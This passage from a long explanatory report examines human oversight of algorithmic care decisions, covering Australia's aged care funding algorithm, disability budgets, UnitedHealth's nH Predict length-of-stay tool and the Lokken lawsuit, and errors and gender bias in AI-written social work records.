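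Assessors can use this override to raise a level but not to lower one. If a missed need does more harm than an unneeded service, there is a good reason for this restriction, but it also means that overrides can only add to spending. Because priority is relative, moving one client forward in the queue also makes others wait longer, even if nobody lowers their category.

The governing Labor party opposed the bill, which had not become law when the Ombudsman reported. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, promised instead to introduce human oversight of contested results. The government had also arranged that, from 29 June, an assessment with a clear input error could go back to the assessor.

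In October the government announced a route to review for people in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Anderson doubted that letting assessors refer wrong results to the department would be enough, and wanted assessors to be able to correct the results themselves. The government has also announced an independent review of the rules for funding and priority, to be published in the first half of 2027.

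A Senate committee sided with the Ombudsman in November. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

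### The case for a fixed result

The government defends the fixed result as a way to share limited funding consistently and equitably. The department's talking points for the launch gave the same reason for the limits on overrides. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), Rae added that the previous system had been unfit for purpose, with people waiting up to 10 months just for an assessment while about A$4 billion went unspent.

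These delays are a good reason to adopt a faster, standard assessment but a weaker one to prohibit overrides, because an assessor who wants to change a result has already visited the client and completed the form. Hal Swerissen, a public health professor at La Trobe University, told SBS News that he welcomed standardised processes but that the algorithm would inevitably make some errors.

A fixed rule guarantees that identical answers lead to identical funding, but two assessors may record different answers for the same client. In the 2023 trial, for example, whether a client took a memory test depended partly on whether the assessor had received the department's reminder. Overrides would add another source of variation, but they could also correct some of the differences that assessors' answers introduce. To find out which effect is larger, the department could send two assessors to the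 same clients and compare how much their funding levels differ before and after each assessor's changes.

Assessors who can override a funding decision might do so more often for clients with articulate or persistent relatives, but removing that power may not make decisions fairer. Clients then have to ask for a review to correct a result, often without knowing the reasons for the score. Persistent relatives help at least as much with a review, and people who live alone or have dementia are at a disadvantage. Someone would have to compare groups of clients under both arrangements to show which is fairer.

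The limited budget is a serious constraint, but the cost of overrides depends on how many packages assessors raise. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026. If assessors moved 5% of them up one level, about 19,500 people would get more funding, at a cost of roughly A$100 million to A$390 million a year. That is less than 1% of the aged care budget, which Rae put at A$44 billion. Moving 30% up one level would cost six times as much, but so many changes would suggest that the algorithm needed repair.

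More money may not buy more care if providers lack staff. A member of parliament, Rebekha Sharkie, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed the providers' limited capacity. More than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help. If carers are scarce, giving one client more hours can delay someone else's care. This is a reason to monitor overrides, and perhaps to limit them, but an underfunded client's level is still wrong. When the rule prevents a justified override, the government saves money and the client gets less care than they need.

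### How much a few overrides can change

Even a few overrides can have large effects, so limiting their number may not be a safe compromise. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek et al., 2024) separates two roles that discussions of oversight often merge. A strategic decision-maker introduces an algorithm to pursue policy goals, and a practical decision-maker checks its recommendations and makes the final decisions. In Australia, the government is the strategic decision-maker, and assessors would be the practical decision-makers if they regained the power to override.

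The researchers simulated this arrangement on a standard machine learning dataset. The overall results shifted considerably, even though the overseer could override only a limited number of the algorithm's recommendations.

Suppose an algorithm ranks 1,000 applicants and gives 100 of them urgent priority, and an assessor is allowed to change only 20 of the 1,000 decisions, or 2%. If she moves 10 people into the urgent group and 10 out, she changes who gets 10% of the urgent places. With 50 changes split the same way, a quarter of the places would go to different people. Even a small allowance could prevent much of the harm if she moves up clients with fast-progressing illnesses, but it could undo the fairness the algorithm was meant to provide if she chooses those whose families complain most.

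Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that an overseer who lacks information, or whose values differ from the policymaker's, can work against the policy's goals. This supports the government's concern about consistency. But they propose making the overseer's role transparent and providing explanations suited to it, whereas Australia removed the overseer's role in setting funding levels. The simulation used no real assessors or clients, so it shows how much influence a few changes can have, but not how well care staff would make them.

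### Disability funding in Australia

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, has moved between adjustable and fixed budgets. In its earlier planning system, the NDIS used a participant's answers to calculate a "typical support package", a sum based on people of similar age, disability and level of function. Planners started from this sum and could raise or lower it to match the support that was reasonable and necessary under the law.

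In 2020 the government proposed "independent assessments". Health professionals who did not know the participant would use standard questionnaires, and the results would help set the participant's budget. Disabled people and their organisations objected that a stranger with a standard form would miss important needs. The government dropped the plan in July 2021, after state and territory ministers refused to support it.

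A standardised assessment later returned in another form when a 2024 law provided for a support needs assessment and a prescribed method for converting it into a budget. Parliament passed further legislation in August 2026. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the scheme as moving towards computer-guided tools that generate budgets, which critics fear will amount to "robo-planning".

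The old packages and a calculated budget might come from similar questions, but they differ in what a planner can do when the sum is too small. A right to a new assessment helps a participant whose answers were recorded wrongly. It does little for a participant whose need the method leaves out, because correct answers would produce the same inadequate budget.

### Indicative budgets in England

English councils can use a formula to help set a person's budget without being bound by the result. A resource allocation system gives points to answers about the person's needs and converts the points into an indicative budget. Staff then plan the person's support and work out its cost. The final budget must be enough to meet the needs the council has a legal duty to meet, regardless of the indicative budget.

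Two court cases established how councils may use such systems. In *Savva*, decided in 2010, an older woman with several health problems challenged the budget the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea had given her. The Court of Appeal accepted the formula as a starting point but held that the council had to give her adequate reasons for the final sum. It thought such reasons could often be brief, and that in her case a list of the services she needed, the time assumed for each and the hourly cost would be enough.

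The Supreme Court went into more detail in 2012 in *KM v Cambridgeshire County Council*. KM was a young man born without eyes who had severe physical and learning disabilities. The council offered him about £85,000 a year, while an independent social worker had put the cost of meeting his needs at about £157,000. Lord Wilson explained that once a council has an indicative sum, it must work out in reasonable detail what the services the person requires would cost, to see whether the sum is too high, too low or about right.

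KM still lost. The court thought the council should have explained its figure in more detail, but did not find the figure itself unlawful. The judgment therefore entitles clients to a proper calculation, but not to the budget their own expert recommends.

Costing each person's services takes staff time, which Australia's assessment service lacked. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An indicative sum can also become the final one by habit, as a busy planner may fit the support to that figure, especially if a larger budget needs a manager's approval. A council can check for this by comparing indicative and final sums across many clients. If they almost always match, either the formula is very good or the individual costing has become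 a formality.

### Four ways to divide the decision

These systems use four designs that differ in who can change a result and when. In the earlier example, Daniel lives alone with diabetes and needs 21 hours of care a week. The formula gives him 14 because the form leaves out his need for help with meals and insulin.

| Design | Example | What happens to Daniel | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | Support at Home since November 2025 | He gets 14 hours unless he wins a review | Needs outside the form stay unmet |
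| Referral upward | Australia's planned review route | His assessor asks the department to change the result, and he waits | Delay and narrow entry criteria |
| Override with reasons | The Ombudsman's proposal, with a duty to give reasons | His assessor sets 21 hours and records why | Uneven or mistaken overrides |
| Indicative result only | English councils | A planner costs the help he needs and reaches 21 hours | More staff time, or a formula that decides by habit |

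A fixed result is the quickest and cheapest design when the algorithm is right. It also depends more than any other design on the algorithm's accuracy, because nobody who meets the client can correct a mistake. Sending back assessments with clear input errors would help a client whose assessor typed the wrong code, but it would not help Daniel, whose form contains no errors.

Referral lets a small central team treat similar cases alike and see patterns that no single assessor would notice. If 40 assessors refer clients who cannot manage their insulin, the team should change the questionnaire instead of granting 40 exceptions. This works only if someone analyses the referrals, and Anderson found that the department had made too little use of complaints to detect faults. A test of "exceptional circumstances" could also exclude Daniel, because living alone with diabetes is not exceptional.

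An override lets someone who has met the client correct the decision before he loses any care. Requiring staff to give reasons creates a record that others can check, but too much paperwork discourages justified overrides. In a case like Daniel's, one or two sentences about the fact that the form missed would be enough. The agency could then have a second professional review a random sample of overrides, along with a sample of accepted results so that agreeing with the algorithm isn't the safer choice for staff.

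An indicative result suits complex care packages best, because a small error in the formula can deprive the client of a lot of funding and staff have to plan the services in detail anyway. It is harder to justify for a client who needs two hours of cleaning a week. An agency can therefore combine designs. For instance, it can let assessors change a result by one level with brief reasons but require a detailed costing for larger changes.

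Before barring assessors from changing an algorithm's results, an agency should know how often the algorithm is wrong and how often assessors' changes would make its results worse. Australia's independent review could measure both. Clinicians who had not seen the algorithm's results could assess a random sample of clients, including people who never complained, and set a level for each. The reviewers could then compare those levels with the algorithm's and with those the original assessors would have chosen.

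## Clinical review of predicted rehabilitation stays

Australian assessors cannot change a funding level that they think is wrong. By contrast, American insurers that use software to judge requests for rehabilitation say the software can only approve care and that a physician must make any final refusal on medical grounds. The dispute is over how much those physicians, and the staff who prepare their cases, decide.

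Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed payment for each member, so they keep more money when a stay is shorter. According to KFF, traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, paid an average of $16,000 in 2023 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy, and $24,000 for one in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, where therapy is more intensive. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorization, for a skilled nursing facility stay.

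Patients who receive less care do not always do worse. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than other Medicare patients but did as well or better. Such comparisons mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, which developed the best-known prediction tool.

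### How nH Predict produces a discharge date

The tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, it compares the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million past patients to produce an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. The lawsuit also alleges that the tool does not account for a patient's other illnesses or any they catch in the facility, according to Thubron's *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*.

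If the algorithm is trained on past stays, it uses their length as a proxy for need. A patient who went home on day 14 because the insurer stopped paying would look the same in the data as one who had recovered by then.

A naviHealth document obtained by the Senate subcommittee projected 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients", for a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day, though this single case does not show how often that happened.

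The process starts while the patient is still in hospital. A January 2022 presentation from UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, describes a naviHealth care coordinator running nH Predict to find the "optimal" place for the patient's recovery and then authorising that placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was mistaken if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

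Once the patient is in a facility, a case manager follows their progress and can support a longer stay or refer the case to a physician. If the physician decides that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria, the insurer issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date payment will end. The patient can appeal, leave, or stay at their own expense. The predicted date can influence this process without appearing in the final decision. For example, a case manager might refer a patient on day 15 instead of day 20 because of it.

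### Why an average is a poor limit

Suppose that similar patients need 16.6 days on average and that their needs are spread evenly around that figure. Half of them need longer. If the needs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (*σ*) of 5 days, about 27% of patients need at least three more days and 16% need at least five more. Among those who need longer, the average shortfall is

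*σ* × √(2/π) ≈ 4 days.

A more accurate algorithm would reduce *σ*, and with it the shortfall, but half the patients would still need longer than predicted.

Needs may also be spread unevenly, because a few patients have complications and recover very slowly. If nine patients need 14 days and a tenth needs 44, the average is 17. Only one patient needs more than the average, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would leave that person 27 days short.

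The average stay of people with the same diagnosis can still help a family plan when to prepare the home and a case manager decide when to look closely at the patient's progress. By day 16, however, the therapist knows whether this patient can climb the stairs to their flat, which is better evidence than the average.

### Targets for staying close to the prediction

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, says naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. It says staff who missed the target risked discipline.

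For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. In the example above, fewer than 3% of patients would need a stay that close to the prediction. The target would be easier to meet if managers applied it to the average of a case manager's patients, because long and short stays would partly cancel out. But even if the algorithm were right on average and every patient left exactly when ready, the average for 100 patients would fall outside the 1% range by chance about three-quarters of the time. A case manager would need roughly 3,500 patients to be 95% sure of meeting the target. With fewer patients, a case manager could reliably meet it only by moving discharges towards the predicted dates.

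The lawsuit also alleges that the companies deliberately limited "their employees' discretion to deviate" from nH Predict and disciplined and dismissed those who did not comply, according to WSFL-TV's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*. Employees allegedly could not show the algorithm's reports to patients or their doctors, who would then have had no chance to point out what it had missed. Case managers complained to STAT's reporters of similar pressure, as Drop Site News' *Lever Time” Presents* recounts.

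UnitedHealth, like naviHealth, says the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage. Its subsidiary Optum Health added that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, according to Thubron.

This reply does not rule out the target, because a physician could apply Medicare's criteria to every case while a target influenced which patients case managers referred, and when. The Senate subcommittee relied on STAT's reporting for its account of the targets, and warned that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to show up in computer code or official communications.

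When staff have a target for keeping stays close to the predicted length, every justified exception counts against the person who makes it. This discourages correction more directly than Robodebt's targets for the number of debt notices did.

### What investigators found about refusals

The subcommittee examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period. Regulators collected only the overall rate, so they could not have seen the increase in post-acute refusals.

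The steepest rise was in skilled nursing facilities, where UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The other two insurers also refused post-acute care more often than other services in 2022, CVS at about three times its rate for all services and Humana at more than 16 times.

These figures count requests to enter a facility. They do not include patients whose coverage ended too early, for whom a predicted length of stay matters most. The timing also does not prove that nH Predict caused the rise. The subcommittee called the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

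UnitedHealthcare's tests of a different tool give more direct evidence that software can change what clinicians decide. In early 2021 the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to reviewers. According to an internal committee's minutes, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. The company attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original review had missed, and the committee approved the model provisionally. The subcommittee noted that clinicians still made the refusals. The extra refusals could have been corrections or mistakes, and telling which would require comparing them with what the patients needed.

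A later investigation suggests that many refusals of nursing facility care were wrong. The inspector general of the US health department published it in June 2026 as *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in post-acute and long-term care, 19 insurers together refused 12% of requests for admission to a nursing facility in June 2024, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients or providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

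naviHealth processed half of all these requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers' own teams and 9% for other contractors, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers whose members lose income when insurers refuse a stay. The difference could reflect naviHealth's methods or a different mix of patients. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals, as HEALTH CARE un-covered reports.

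Refusals were far more common for more intensive care. MedCity News (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for June 2024, which include long-term care hospitals for critically ill patients:

| | Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | Long-term care hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth Group: requests refused | 66% | 71% |
| Humana: requests refused | 54% | 72% |
| CVS Health: requests refused | 51% | 80% |
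| Other insurers: requests refused | 41% | 42% |
| All insurers: appealed refusals reversed | 43% | 36% |

As with the reviews in Australia, these reversal rates do not measure the share of all refusals that were wrong. A review that includes people who never appealed gives a better estimate. The inspector general did such a review on a sample of requests for many kinds of care that insurers had refused in 2019, and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. The subcommittee reports that this would amount to 84,812 wrongly refused requests in a year. Post-acute care was among the areas where such refusals were most likely.

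### The Lokken lawsuit

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* may show how much nH Predict influenced decisions to end coverage. The families of two deceased patients filed the class action in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

According to Medscape's summary of the complaint, Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell and broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He spent a month in a nursing facility before his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later, the insurer said he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. His appeal failed, and he paid around $150,000 to stay for about another year, until his death. The other patient, Dale Tetzloff, was recovering from a stroke when his coverage ended after 20 days. An appeal extended it to 40 days, but his doctor had recommended 100.

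In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken had one of its plans, that his medical records show the fractures, that he received physical therapy in early July 2022 and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies wrongdoing and says it followed the law and acceptable industry standards.

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would be two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. The other 998 refusals could all have been right or all wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often the algorithm was wrong.

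In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the case to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He ruled that federal Medicare law blocked several state-law claims. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) reports that the surviving claims concern whether the company broke the terms of its Evidence of Coverage, the document that describes members' coverage. The court is therefore deciding a contract dispute, so a ruling for the families would not necessarily restrict how other insurers use predictions.

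Law360 reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to give the families internal records, including any that show whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. The records could also show what the company told its staff to do when a patient needed a longer stay than predicted.

In May 2026, Elkins expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 and gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because in September she extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

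As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class or decided whether the algorithm determined anyone's coverage. It may never decide the coverage question if it accepts UnitedHealth's arguments that Medicare law also blocks the remaining claims and that patients should have completed the appeals process before suing. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group also asked to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a regulator has approved. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action.

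### Rules that require an individual decision

Since January 2024, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage insurers from substituting an algorithm's output for the patient's own circumstances when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity.

The rules also limit an insurer's reasons for denying coverage. The insurer must cover what traditional Medicare would cover, and can apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. If a patient meets Medicare's criteria for a nursing facility, the insurer must cover that care and cannot send the patient home instead because home care is cheaper.

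In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, clarified that an insurer may use AI to help predict a patient's length of stay but must base its decision about medical necessity on the individual patient. An insurer therefore cannot lawfully end coverage just because the patient has reached the predicted end of the stay, such as day 17. It needs evidence that the patient no longer meets the coverage criteria.

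The subcommittee objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep a predicted date from influencing the person who assesses the patient. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and adopt rules against undue influence on reviewers. CMS had already declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used in a decision, because it thought the extra work would outweigh the benefit. Without that information, a regulator cannot easily tell whether a reviewer weighed the prediction or merely followed it.

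Some states have gone further than requiring a review. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans and insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can make that decision. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, since a group average may not fit an individual patient.

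SB 1120 probably does little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans. It does more for people with commercial insurance that California regulates. For older patients in post-acute rehabilitation, the federal rules and their enforcement matter more than the state law.

The evidence published since the rules changed offers little reassurance. The inspector general's data come from June 2024, five months after the rules took effect. In 2026 two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS asking for more recent figures. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Blumenthal's office, includes the letter to Humana, which asks how many patients received notices ending their nursing facility coverage, how long they had stayed by then, how many appealed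 successfully, and how soon the insurer tried again to end coverage after losing an appeal. The senators set a deadline of 28 July 2026.

Prior authorization with AI is also spreading beyond private plans. KFF notes that CMS is testing AI tools for prior authorization of a limited set of services in traditional Medicare.

### What a clinician's signature proves

A physician's signature on a refusal shows that a qualified person took responsibility for it, but not that the physician would have reached the same decision without the prediction.

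The time spent on a case is one clue to how carefully it was reviewed. In a separate lawsuit about a Cigna system called PxDx, the plaintiffs allege that doctors denied claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. If that is true, the doctors could not have read the patients' files before approving the denials. But a faster review is not always worse. UnitedHealthcare found that software pointing clinicians to relevant evidence saved six to ten minutes per request. Whether this harmed patients depends on whether reviewers used to spend those minutes searching for documents or thinking about the case.

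Even a physician with enough time depends on the file. If the case manager's summary says that a patient can walk 50 metres with a frame but omits the stairs at home, the physician may conclude in good faith that the patient is ready to leave. A case manager with a target has a reason to refer the file early and to stop looking for facts that would support a longer stay. The physician's independence then doesn't protect the patient, because the file was already incomplete when it arrived.

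Reviewers may also see the software's recommendations. CVS told the subcommittee that its reviewers could see those from its predictive tools, but that it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base their decisions on them. In the child protection trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania, seeing a prediction helped staff make better decisions. But those staff had no target for agreeing with the predictions, and their agencies did not profit from one kind of error.

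Removing the software would not make every review independent, because an employer can also push clinicians towards refusal through training. Humana trained its reviewers to treat long-term care hospitals as a "high-cost intervention" and gave them strategies for explaining refusals. Its refusal rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, though the rise may partly reflect Humana's relaxing of some requirements during the pandemic. The subcommittee could not determine how far Humana used predictive tools to refuse care. A law that reserves refusals for clinicians would not prevent this pressure from employers.

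A regulator could test whether the signatures reflect individual decisions by comparing the dates coverage ended with the dates the algorithm predicted. In the earlier example, where needs vary by a standard deviation of 5 days, about 8% of patients would be ready to leave within half a day of the prediction. If coverage ended within that window for 40% of patients, the prediction was probably influencing the decisions. Some of the clustering could come from families and facilities that had planned around the date, so the regulator should also have physicians assess a random sample of patients without seeing the prediction. The statistics the senators requested do not include predicted dates, and without them nobody outside the insurers can make the comparison.

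## Checking AI-written notes, assessments and plans

A physician who reviews a refusal of rehabilitation depends on a file that someone else prepared. In many social work offices, generative AI now drafts part of that file, and the social worker has to check the text before others rely on it. Social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text-based work, according to an estimate cited by Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, says that they spend about 20% of the week face to face with clients and that 85 local authorities used the same AI transcription tool in 2025.

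### From the visit to the decision

Transcription tools include Magic Notes, made by the company Beam, and Minute, which the British government built for local authorities (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). These tools record a conversation and transcribe it. A language model then uses the transcript to draft a summary, assessment or plan. The social worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system, where managers, other agencies and sometimes a court may use it to make decisions.

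Not everyone follows all of these steps. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an English organisation that advises on social care law, some social workers record a meeting but write the report themselves. Others never record clients, but dictate or type their notes into the tool afterwards. AI can also summarise an existing case file, which may cover decades and be too long for anyone to read in full.

Transcripts, summaries and draft plans can go wrong in different ways. A transcript may contain the wrong words, especially when the speaker has a strong accent or a speech impediment. A summary leaves out most of the conversation, so the software has to select what matters. A draft plan may propose something that nobody in the meeting said.

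### Inventions, omissions and changes of wording

The most alarming errors in AI-written records are fabricated statements. One social worker found that a record described a client's suicidal thoughts, although nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. She could check this against the recording because a false statement gives the reviewer something specific to look for.

Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page points to them. In another case, a document mentioned trivial matters such as the weather or a pet instead of focusing on the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child. A reviewer who was at the meeting may remember the arguments, but anyone else would have to read the whole transcript to find what the summary left out.

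AI can also make a fact sound milder or more serious than it is. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who used ChatGPT to draft documents. Someone had used a doll for sexual purposes, and the draft called it an "age-appropriate toy". The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection. A reviewer could confirm from the original notes that the doll existed, but would also need to understand its significance to notice the error.

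Finally, the client's own words can be lost. If a man says "I'm frightened of the stairs", the tool may write that he "reports reduced confidence with mobility". CASCAIDr says AI-written records tend to be more formal and clinical than current good practice recommends. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

A recording can confirm what people said, but it won't show that the fridge was empty or that the client looked at her son before answering. If the worker dictated the notes after the visit, there is no recording of the client at all, and the only check on the draft is the worker's memory or handwritten notes. CRCC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) and Guiding Statements*, which advises American rehabilitation counsellors, notes that tools which work from a counsellor's own summary raise fewer privacy concerns.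 However, these tools also leave counsellors with less to check the draft against.

Errors become harder to correct once the text is in the case system. If a worker uses one draft for the visit note, the assessment and the care plan, a later reviewer will find the same statement three times and may take this as confirmation, even though all three came from the same draft. Even a doctor's letter may no longer be fully independent of AI. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 98% of British family doctors have access to AI transcription through one digital platform.

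### How long social workers spend checking

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research organisation, studied how social workers use AI transcription tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025 and grouped what people said into themes. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and experts from industry and universities. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the study in a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish organisation for children's care, which is transcribed in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

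The invented suicidal thoughts, the missing family arguments and the "horrific" language all come from these interviews. Social workers also found misspelt names and the names of the wrong people. The study is good evidence that such errors happen, but 39 interviews cannot show how often.

Most of the social workers were nonetheless enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes now and then. Some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years, and many said they listened better when they did not have to take notes.

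The time they spent checking varied just as much. Some skimmed a draft for about two minutes, looking for glaring errors, then pasted it into the case system. Others checked it line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Parker says some spent hours checking.

Two minutes is too short to check an AI-written summary against the full transcript. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute produces about 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. In two minutes, a social worker can read a 500-word summary and compare it with what she remembers. This may be enough on the same afternoon, but it is much less reliable a week and a dozen visits later. She could save time by replaying only the passages behind the most serious statements, such as a threat or a diagnosis, which would reveal whether those were invented but not what the summary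 left out.

None of the social workers said that AI errors had got through their own checks, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. They may have missed errors of their own without knowing it, though they may also all have been unusually careful. Councils didn't know how many errors got through either, because their evaluations mostly counted hours saved and rarely tested the accuracy of the records.

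The Scottish council area of Dumfries and Galloway has a stricter rule than many. Its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, told the webinar that staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it before copying it into the case system. Line managers then check that records are personal to the child or family and do not read as if AI had written them. A manager who was not at the meeting can recognise generic language but will probably not notice that an important fact is missing.

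Morgan compared the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits the transcript better than the summary, because a typist does not decide which parts of a conversation to leave out. The council's pilot saved staff up to nine hours a week on average, according to staff reports and the council's data. Morgan has promised not to use the saved time to give staff more cases. Larger caseloads would leave them less time for checking.

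Parker, an associate director at the Institute, points out that AI-written records may still be as good as, or better than, an overstretched social worker's notes. People also forget things and choose careless words. To test this, a council could have staff write notes without AI on a sample of recorded visits, then ask independent readers to compare the staff and AI versions with the recordings.

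### Gender bias in summaries of care records

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether AI summarises the same needs differently for men and women. Rickman started with real records, using the short descriptions of needs that social workers had written when assessing older people receiving care from a London council.

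Rickman used an AI model to produce a second version of each description in which only the person's gender differed, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". He left out records about domestic violence and records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He also discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. This left 617 pairs.

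Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, served as benchmarks, while Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 came out in 2024. Each pair of descriptions differed only in gender, so any consistent difference between the summaries of men and women had to come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. The older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most. These are some of the words that Gemma used at significantly different rates:

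| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |

Gemma also used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men. Two programs that rate the emotional tone of text scored its summaries of men as more negative. A more negative summary in a care record can help the client by making their needs more visible.

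Two summaries of the same notes describe an 84-year-old living alone. One describes a man with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and the other describes a woman who is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's refers to "health complications".

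These models can produce a different summary each time they run, so a single pair could differ by chance. The totals are stronger evidence, and Rickman got similar results when he repeated the test with about 400 artificial case notes.

Rickman also checked whether the models had made up illnesses. He searched for 54 medical terms in all 29,616 summaries and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term absent from the original. The gender gap therefore came mainly from the models leaving out women's problems rather than inventing men's. This does not mean that inventions are equally rare in transcription tools, because the models worked from short, tidy texts and Rickman did not search for invented events or remarks.

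#### How milder wording could reduce care

Suppose a care manager reads the summaries of 20 new referrals to decide whom to visit first. A man described as having poor mobility and no care package looks urgent, while a woman described as independent seems able to wait. When an assessor finally visits her, the summary has already suggested that she copes well, so the assessor may ask fewer questions about washing or falls. If this lowers her scores on the assessment form, a formula may give her fewer hours of care.

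Rickman thinks a face-to-face assessment should correct some of the first impression, but he considers it optimistic to expect it to remove the whole effect. His study did not have care managers read the summaries or use them to allocate care, so the idea that milder wording leads to less care is plausible but untested.

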